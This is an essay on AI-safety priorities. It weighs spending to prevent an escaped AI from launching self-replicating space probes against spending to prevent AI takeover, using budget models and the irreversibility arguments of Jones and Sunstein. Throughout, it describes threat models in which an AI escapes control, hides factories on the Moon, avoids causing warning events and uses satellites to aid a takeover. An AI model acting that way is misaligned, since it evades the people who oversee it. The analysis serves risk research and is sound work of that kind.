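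The expert panel's answers suggest a different future, in which people might spend up to 70 years alongside AI that could run an entire industrial chain. In the rapid scenario, AI can match the best people at physical work by 2030, yet the median expert sees only a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. A rogue launch without takeover is most plausible in a future like this, because an AI would have decades to escape and build a probe while human governments still ruled the Earth. So if someone expects AI to become very capable, a lower estimate of takeover gives them more reason to ask about launches.

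### Can the space work wait?

Forethought accepts that people should leave some problems to a future aligned superintelligence. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. But people should work on a problem earlier if it will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, or if an opportunity to solve it will disappear first. Forethought expects the risk of takeover to arrive early, and it lists space governance among the areas where opportunities may disappear.

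Rules written now could last a long time. In 2025 Forethought expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Diplomacy is also slow, and superintelligence might not speed it up much. Forethought thinks AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a treaty that took four years to negotiate would have to deal with at least 40 years of new technology by the time countries signed it.

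Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country had superintelligence, it would have no reason to share. The two countries could agree in advance to divide the Solar System or the stars, and a country with a guaranteed share might feel less pressure to rush out an unsafe AI.

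These are good reasons to start early on rules for people. They carry less weight for rogue launches, because an AI that has escaped human control won't respect a treaty about who owns the asteroids. The more serious problem with waiting is that defenses take time to build. A trustworthy AI might quickly design a better telescope network, but people would still have to build and launch it. Putting off launch prevention is safe only if that AI arrives, and people build what it recommends, before a hostile AI can send a probe. If one company solved alignment and a careless rival released an unaligned system a year later, people might have only that year to prepare.

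According to Forethought, the limit on interstellar travel that MacAskill proposes would give people time to consult superintelligence about the larger decisions. But people would have to negotiate the limit beforehand, so even a policy of waiting requires some early work.

### A disagreement about postponing

Stone debated the question online with a critic who saw little value in early space governance if advanced AI is close. The critic argued that if the AI's makers fail to align it, everything goes badly, and if they succeed, the AI reshapes whatever people have arranged in space.

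Stone agreed that early work might matter little in those two cases but thought many futures lay between them. Several AI systems might serve rival governments, or one might obey only its owner. AI might also become good enough to build self-replicating factories without becoming wise about politics, or leaders might ignore its advice. In such futures, whoever already controlled the launch sites, fuel depots and best parts of the Moon could keep that advantage.

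The critic replied that Stone had only described failures of AI safety or limits on what AI can do. These would affect everything, so the critic saw space as an arbitrary place to start. If advanced AI locked in existing arrangements, it would also lock in dictatorships and inequality on Earth, which matter far more in the near term. The critic concluded that people should work on the AI itself, because nobody can fix the whole world in the next ten years.

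The critic also doubted that much industry would reach space before advanced AI. Even at $200 per kilogram, the price Google hopes for, launching one ordinary solar panel would cost about $4,000, 10 to 30 times its retail price. Panels built for space can be much lighter than rooftop ones, but the doubt about timing is reasonable. Stone himself says space governance matters more if an intelligence explosion comes closer to 2060 than to 2030, which would give companies more time to build in space first.

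The critic is right that people should fix the cause before its many effects, and that space is only one area where early advantages could become permanent. But backups still have value. Buildings have fire doors because fire prevention sometimes fails, even though safe wiring comes first. The exchange also mixes two reasons for working on space. Stone's examples mostly concern people who gain power through space industry, and protecting against them would not necessarily protect against an AI that hides in a lunar mine.

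### If safety on Earth works only in part

The Earth-first argument is strongest if safety work either succeeds or fails completely. If it succeeds only in part, better security on Earth could, for instance, stop an escaped AI from taking over without stopping it from leaving the planet.

Suppose that, in the model above, security reduces *a*, the chance that an escaped AI takes over, from 50% to 10% and changes nothing else. The probability of takeover falls from 10% to 2%. The probability of a rogue launch without takeover rises from 0.9% to about 1.6%, because more escaped AIs fail to take over and may try a launch instead.

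| | Before | After better security |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of takeover | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of a launch without takeover | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Expected lost share | 10.45% | 2.8% |
| Part of that loss due to launches | 4% | 29% |

The security is clearly worth having, since it prevents almost three-quarters of the expected loss. But it also makes launch prevention 80% more valuable, even without counting the extra motive it gives an AI to leave. An Earth-first programme that mostly guarded data centres and power grids would therefore need launch controls sooner than one that made AI trustworthy.

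Partial failures on Earth may give people some warning. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute sees a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and some forecasters expected warnings to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happened. But such rules would probably deal with whatever had just gone wrong, such as a failed power grid or a cyberattack. An AI that planned to leave Earth quietly would try to avoid causing any warning event.

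People could also seize space for themselves while keeping their AI fully obedient. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its lead in launches to keep other countries out of space. SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying regularly. Forethought argued in an earlier essay that people will probably be able to seize power with AI's help before an AI can take over, because an AI would find it easier to take control with help from people who already had some power.

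Aligning AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent this and could even make it easier. The summit attendees seem to share this concern. Most wanted more resources for preventing people from taking over with AI's help, while on average they slightly favored spending less on misaligned AI. Nearly all of that lean came from those who expected advanced AI later than 2032. A commenter also pointed out that memos by prominent figures had promoted concern about human takeover to the group beforehand.

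The danger from people strengthens the case for space governance as a whole, but only part of the case for preventing rogue launches. For example, telescopes that watch the Moon would help against both people and AI, while a rule that divides asteroids fairly between countries would help only against people.

### How many people work on each problem?

Moorhouse's profile counts 400 to 500 people who work directly on space governance, mostly on legal and military questions. It estimates that fewer than five do research from a long-term perspective, together doing perhaps the work of one full-time person. Stone has since given a higher estimate of 10 to 15 people, who do the work of about three full-time staff. Hardly any of this work concerns rogue launches.

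Stone and Chase Hamilton are now setting up an organisation to continue this work outside Forethought. They plan to study orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI in space surveillance. Research on all three would be useful for detecting or preventing a rogue launch, though the founders have wider aims. The total amount of work on space governance may grow only slightly at first, because Forethought has just finished a six-month research project on the subject and Stone expects Forethought to do less once the new group is running.

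Many more people work on preventing takeover. The 59 summit attendees, who include only some of the leaders in AI safety and related fields, outnumber Stone's three full-time equivalents by about twenty to one. The Space Futures Initiative lost the support of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX when the exchange collapsed in 2022, and many people in the field seem to have moved to AI safety or to research on preventing extreme suffering, according to Stone.

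The summit attendees broadly agreed that AI safety is now short of talented people more than money. Moving an alignment researcher into space governance would worsen that shortage. But Stone and Hamilton plan to work mostly with space lawyers, officials and companies, and few of those people would otherwise be doing alignment research.

We can roughly estimate how much the difference in the fields' sizes might matter. Suppose doubling either field's staff prevents the same fraction of the expected loss that field works on, so each new person achieves less as the field grows. In the original example, launch researchers work on an expected loss of 0.45%, and takeover researchers work on 10.45%, because alignment helps with both dangers. If three people worked on launches, a fourth would do more good there than in takeover prevention as long as the takeover field had more than about 70 people.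 If doubling the launch field prevented only a tenth as large a fraction of its loss, the takeover field would need more than about 700 people for the same to be true.

The lower effectiveness is easy to believe. One commenter on Stone's post, who helps decide which commercial space research gets grants, thought the field suffered less from neglect than from the difficulty of making progress, because countries fail to coordinate and nobody can enforce the rules. For example, countries have tested anti-satellite weapons even though everyone in the industry knows that blowing up satellites is a terrible idea. Another commenter, David Manheim, agreed that space governance isn't the most valuable field but thought a small share of effort would be hugely valuable in many possible futures.

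Rules about distant stars might be easier to agree on than rules about weapons. Moorhouse argues that any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the distant future, so governments may care little about claims that matter only then and give them up readily. He also warns that binding rules written now might be worse than rules written later, a worry that applies much less to research. He has since said he doesn't expect binding treaties to hold and wouldn't make space governance the next big priority, though he sees some useful policies that don't need a treaty.

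A neglected field also loses its advantage as people join it. With 30 people working on launches instead of three, the break-even size of the takeover field would rise from 70 to about 700, or to 7,000 on the more pessimistic assumption. A few researchers who worked out how small a replicator could be, and what a hidden factory would look like from Earth, might easily justify their salaries. Hundreds more would be hard to justify unless those first researchers found that a launch was much more likely than it now appears.

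## How much of the priority depends on the launch being irreversible?

The case for preventing rogue launches depends on their being at least partly irreversible, but irreversibility alone isn't enough to justify making them a priority. If people could recover all the galaxies an AI's probes took, the possible loss of those galaxies would be no reason to spend money on prevention. Even if they could recover none, the best amount to spend would still be small as long as a launch without a takeover was unlikely. A simple budget model can quantify this, though all its inputs are illustrative.

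### Dividing a budget between the two dangers

The model needs a rule for how much good each extra dollar does. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in a field with many different problems, each doubling of resources tends to produce about the same amount of progress, because people solve the easier problems first. For example, American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while resources for drug research have grown exponentially.

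Apply that rule to each danger. As in the expected-loss formula, *P* is the danger's probability and *L* is the lost share. Let *x* be the amount people spend on preventing it, and let *k* be its tractability, the fraction of the expected loss that each doubling of *x* prevents. The next dollar then does an amount of good equal to

*k* × *P* × *L* / (*x* × ln 2)

The best split makes this equal for both dangers, so spending on each should be proportional to *P* × *L* × *k*.

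Doubling a $400 million programme costs 40 times as much as doubling a $10 million one, so the larger programme is the right size only if each doubling of it prevents 40 times as much loss as a doubling of the smaller one.

In the base case, takeover has a probability of 10% and a lost share of 1. A launch without a takeover has a probability of 0.5% and a lost share of one half, and the two dangers are equally tractable. The expected losses are 10% for takeover and 0.25% for launches, so launch prevention should get one dollar for every 40 spent on preventing takeover, or about 2.4% of the budget. With the 0.9% launch probability used in the earlier example, it would get 4.3%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

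| Change from the base case | Launch prevention's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| A launch costs nothing permanent (lost share 0) | 0% |
| A launch costs everything (lost share 1) | 4.8% |
| Probability of a launch without takeover is 5% | 20% |
| Launch prevention is one-tenth as tractable | 0.25% |
| Probability of takeover is 2% | 11% |

The lost share can't exceed 1, so proof that a launch was completely irreversible would only double the base-case figure. The estimated probability of a launch could easily be ten times too low or too high, so getting it right matters more. Even with complete irreversibility, launch prevention would deserve half the budget only if a launch without takeover were as likely as a takeover.

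Learning that a launch could be reversed would change the answer more than learning that it could not. If people could reliably contain an AI at Alpha Centauri, it would hold three stars out of more than 10²¹, and under the model, launch prevention would get less than a billionth of a dollar from a trillion-dollar budget. If containment is uncertain, the amount falls between this and the amount for an irreversible launch. A lost share of one half could mean either that the AI is certain to get half the galaxies or that it has an even chance of getting all of them or none.

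*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar economic model for AI risk as a whole. In this model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of the lives at stake. For a rough estimate, Jones assumes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, which gives a ratio of 1.8%. Under his full model, which assumes that spending is more effective, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP each year.

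Jones's main calculation counts only people alive today, so it would not justify any spending to prevent a rogue launch that left Earth unharmed, even if the loss were permanent.

### When a small share justifies more spending

If the United States spent 1% of its GDP, or about $290 billion a year, on the two dangers, even a 2.4% share for launch prevention would be about $7 billion a year. Current spending is far smaller.

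Suppose 1,000 people work on preventing takeover and three work on preventing launches. Under the model, about 24 of them should work on launches. A fourth launch researcher would do about seven times as much good as one more takeover researcher. If launch prevention were one-tenth as tractable, the fourth launch researcher would do slightly less good than one more takeover researcher.

Moving 21 people from preventing takeover to preventing launches would do about as much good as hiring 31 more people to prevent takeover. That is a large benefit from reassigning 21 people, but it would barely change the overall danger, so it matters little whether the right number is 15 or 30.

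These shares describe what everyone spends together, so a donor shouldn't automatically give 2.4% of each donation to launch prevention. A small donor who trusts the model could reasonably give everything to launch prevention while the field is below its best size, but should give it nothing once the field is above that size.

### Do irreversible losses deserve extra caution?

Many people think a permanent loss deserves more caution than its probability and size alone would justify. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective steps against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein (2008) finds two reasons behind this attitude in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*.

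The first is option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Sunstein takes it from a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to log a virgin redwood forest. Suppose logging would earn $10 million, and the standing forest will turn out to be worth either $18 million or nothing, with equal probability. Someone who had to decide today would log it, because the forest is worth only $9 million on average. Someone who could wait a year for the answer would keep the valuable forest or log the worthless one, which is worth $14 million on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth up to $4 million. (The numbers are illustrative.)

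Fisher later gave three conditions for this extra value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, people can expect to learn more, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. A launch that nobody could catch would meet all three. People don't yet know the best use of the galaxies, and their descendants could act on better ideas only if the galaxies were still available. But an AI takeover would also remove the choice of how to use the galaxies, along with every choice about the Earth.

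The extra weight for irreversibility therefore applies to both dangers and cancels out of the comparison. The table adds a third problem, a recoverable harm with the same expected loss and tractability as takeover, and doubles the weight of the two irreversible losses.

| Problem | Budget share, no premium | Budget share, irreversible losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 49.4% | 65.6% |
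| Rogue launch | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Recoverable harm | 49.4% | 32.8% |

Both irreversible dangers gain a third, at the expense of the recoverable harm, but takeover still gets 40 times as much as launches.

A premium for irreversibility would favour preventing a launch or preventing a takeover only if one were harder to reverse than the other. Nobody can recall a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light, whereas people might conceivably overthrow an AI. If they had a 20% chance of doing so and recovering everything, takeover's lost share would fall to 0.8 and launch prevention's share in the original model would rise from 2.4% to 3%. Slow launches would have the opposite effect, since they could leave people decades to respond. The lost share should account for these differences, so adding a premium for permanence would count it twice, although the value of learning more could still justify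 some extra weight.

Sunstein also warns that permanence matters little when the loss is small. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but doesn't require a special principle to prevent it.

His second reason is that some losses, such as the extinction of a tiger species, are different in kind because they take away something unique that money can't replace. This supports preventing takeover more than preventing launches, because human self-government and the Earth's living cultures are unique in a way that one unvisited galaxy among 20 billion is not. Someone who wanted the cosmos left untouched might see the launch of any self-replicating probe as a loss of this kind, but human settlement would also be one.

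Sunstein's earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), proposes a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. The principle rests partly on the difference between risks with known probabilities and situations in which nobody can assign them. Rogue launches fit the second kind well. But the worst takeover is at least as bad as the worst launch, since people could lose the same galaxies and the Earth too, so a rule based on worst cases would also put preventing takeover first.

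Precautions can also be irreversible. Governments can't get back the money they spend on interceptors, and a weapon that controlled every route off the planet might give its owner permanent power. Sunstein therefore concludes that the right premium depends on the losses on all sides. For launches, option value best supports cheap steps that can later be abandoned or expanded, such as research on replicators, better sensors and permits that expire.

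### How far to trust the numbers

The model's most obvious weakness is that nobody has measured the probability of a rogue launch. Even Jones, whose subject has been studied far more, told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly how much spending was right. He ran his own model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

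Someone who can't choose between several launch probabilities should average them, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. Suppose 0.005%, 0.5% and 5% seem equally plausible. Used separately, they imply spending 0.025%, 2.4% and 20% of the budget on launch prevention. Their average, about 1.8%, implies spending 8.4%. Nearly all of that share comes from the 5% estimate, so the result depends on how good the reasons are for taking that estimate seriously. Adding an unsupported high estimate would inflate the budget. Research that ruled out the 5% estimate would cut launch prevention's share by more than two-thirds.

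The doubling rule is also least reliable for a field that hardly exists. Cotton-Barratt expects it to hold only "over a reasonable range" and to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher. Taken literally, the rule makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so every danger gets some money unless its expected loss is exactly zero. In Jones's model, by contrast, the best amount to spend falls to zero when he cuts the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1%, because even the first dollar does less good than ordinary consumption. The best amount to spend on launch prevention could also be zero if the chance of a launch is tiny and nobody knows how to reduce it.

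Even in a well-established field, returns may not follow the doubling rule, under which the next dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy usually assumes something like this rule, but used a flatter curve for the charities that GiveWell recommends. On that curve, the next dollar still does about 77% as much good after a doubling. Because returns fall more slowly, it is worth putting far more of the money into the larger problem. If the same curve applied to both AI dangers, launch prevention's base-case share would fall from 2.4% to about 0.005%, or one dollar in 19,000. Complete irreversibility would then multiply the share by six instead of two, but only to about 0.03%.

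A curve for global health charities may be a poor guide to AI research, but the example shows how much the answer depends on an assumption unrelated to space. The 2.4% figure is reasonable as a starting point for discussion but not as a budget target.

A small amount of monitoring may be useless. A telescope network that covers a tenth of the sky will probably miss a factory hidden in the rest. Suppose the total budget is $1 billion a year and the smallest useful network costs $100 million. The $24 million that the model recommends would buy no useful monitoring, so the choice is between spending $100 million and spending nothing.

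Taking $100 million from takeover prevention would cut its funding by a tenth. If each doubling of that funding prevents 10% of the expected loss from takeover, the cut would increase the expected lost share by about 0.15 percentage points. The expected loss from launches is 0.25 points, so the network would have to prevent about 60% of it to be worth the money. That would be difficult for a network of telescopes, which can't stop anything themselves.

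Researchers could begin more cheaply by working out what a hidden factory would look like, then searching data from telescopes that already track asteroids. Governments could also share the cost of a network with people who want to monitor satellites or find dangerous asteroids. The need for a minimum scale is therefore a stronger objection to building a dedicated network now than to studying whether one would work.

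### Measures that serve both aims

The model treats the two budgets as separate, although some measures reduce both dangers.

The split changes little if alignment work aimed at preventing takeover also reduces launch losses. If that work prevented the same fraction of launch losses as of takeover losses, its total stake would rise from 10% to 10.25%, and launch prevention's share would fall from 2.44% to 2.38%.

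Overlap matters much more when space security also reduces takeover risk, because the expected loss from takeover is so much larger than the loss from launches. Suppose 5% of the expected loss from takeover came from AIs that used satellites or orbital computers, and only space security could reduce that part. Space security would then address an expected loss of 0.75% instead of 0.25%, and its share of the budget would triple to 7.3%. If launches turned out to be fully recoverable, space security would still deserve 5% of the budget, so most of the case for it would not depend on irreversibility.

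Nobody knows whether 5% is right, but part of the takeover risk may well come from space. *AI takeover using space assets*, Stone's 2026 study, describes a space sector with old hardware, poor computer security and fragmented regulation. Satellites alone would probably not be enough for a lasting takeover, mainly because there are backups on the ground. But they could still help an AI with a wider attempt, so the study recommends including space systems in preparations for AI takeover. Better security would also make it harder for an AI to steal the equipment it needed for a launch.

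Computers in orbit make this more pressing. Leicht, in *Escape Velocity*, an essay on AI policy, notes that ideas for stopping a runaway AI usually target data centres, for example by sending in troops or cutting the power. He thinks the Earth may no longer be the best place to build data centres by 2031. The separate shutdown channel suggested earlier as a licence condition would keep shutdown available as a last resort against both a rogue launch and a takeover on Earth.

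Some work on an AI's goals would also make both a rogue launch and a takeover less harmful, though no more reversible. *How to make the future better* suggests that training AI to care about good outcomes could improve the future even if people lost control. An AI that cared somewhat about humanity might leave people a flourishing society on Earth, and might use distant resources for something worthwhile.

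MacAskill's essay also proposes making AIs "modest", so that they gain little from taking over the world. One way is to make an AI discount future rewards heavily. That should discourage launches even more than takeovers, since a probe might need decades to reach another star. Another is to limit how much an AI can want, but this could backfire, because an AI satisfied with a single star might give up on conquering the Earth and still have good reason to leave.

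Space rules can also limit power grabs by people. The table gives rough judgements about how several measures would affect each danger.

| Measure | AI takeover | Rogue launch | Power grab by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI to care about good outcomes | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely if the AI refuses to help |
| Independent shutdown of orbital computers | Less likely | Less likely | Depends on who controls the switch |
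| Shared telescopes watching the Moon and asteroids | Little change | Less likely | Less likely |
| International limits on self-replicating factories | Slightly less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Weapons that can stop any rocket | Possibly more likely | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person, company or country will use space industry to seize lasting power, and that this would waste half the value of the future. The expected loss is 0.5% of the future's value, twice the expected loss from a rogue launch in the base case. If limits on self-replicating factories reduced both risks by the same proportion, two-thirds of their benefit would come from making a human seizure of power less likely. Governments might then have good reason to adopt the limits even if an AI's probes were easy to catch.

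Such limits may also be easier to agree on early. Moorhouse suggests that arms control could work best before anyone has built or tested the weapon, and nobody has yet built a self-replicating factory.

Enforcement is harder. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers capping the resources any one group can own, with an enforcer allowed to own more. A cap would restrain an ambitious company and might stop an AI that had taken over the company's machines. But the enforcer would become the most tempting target for both, and if either captured it, nobody else would have the resources to resist.
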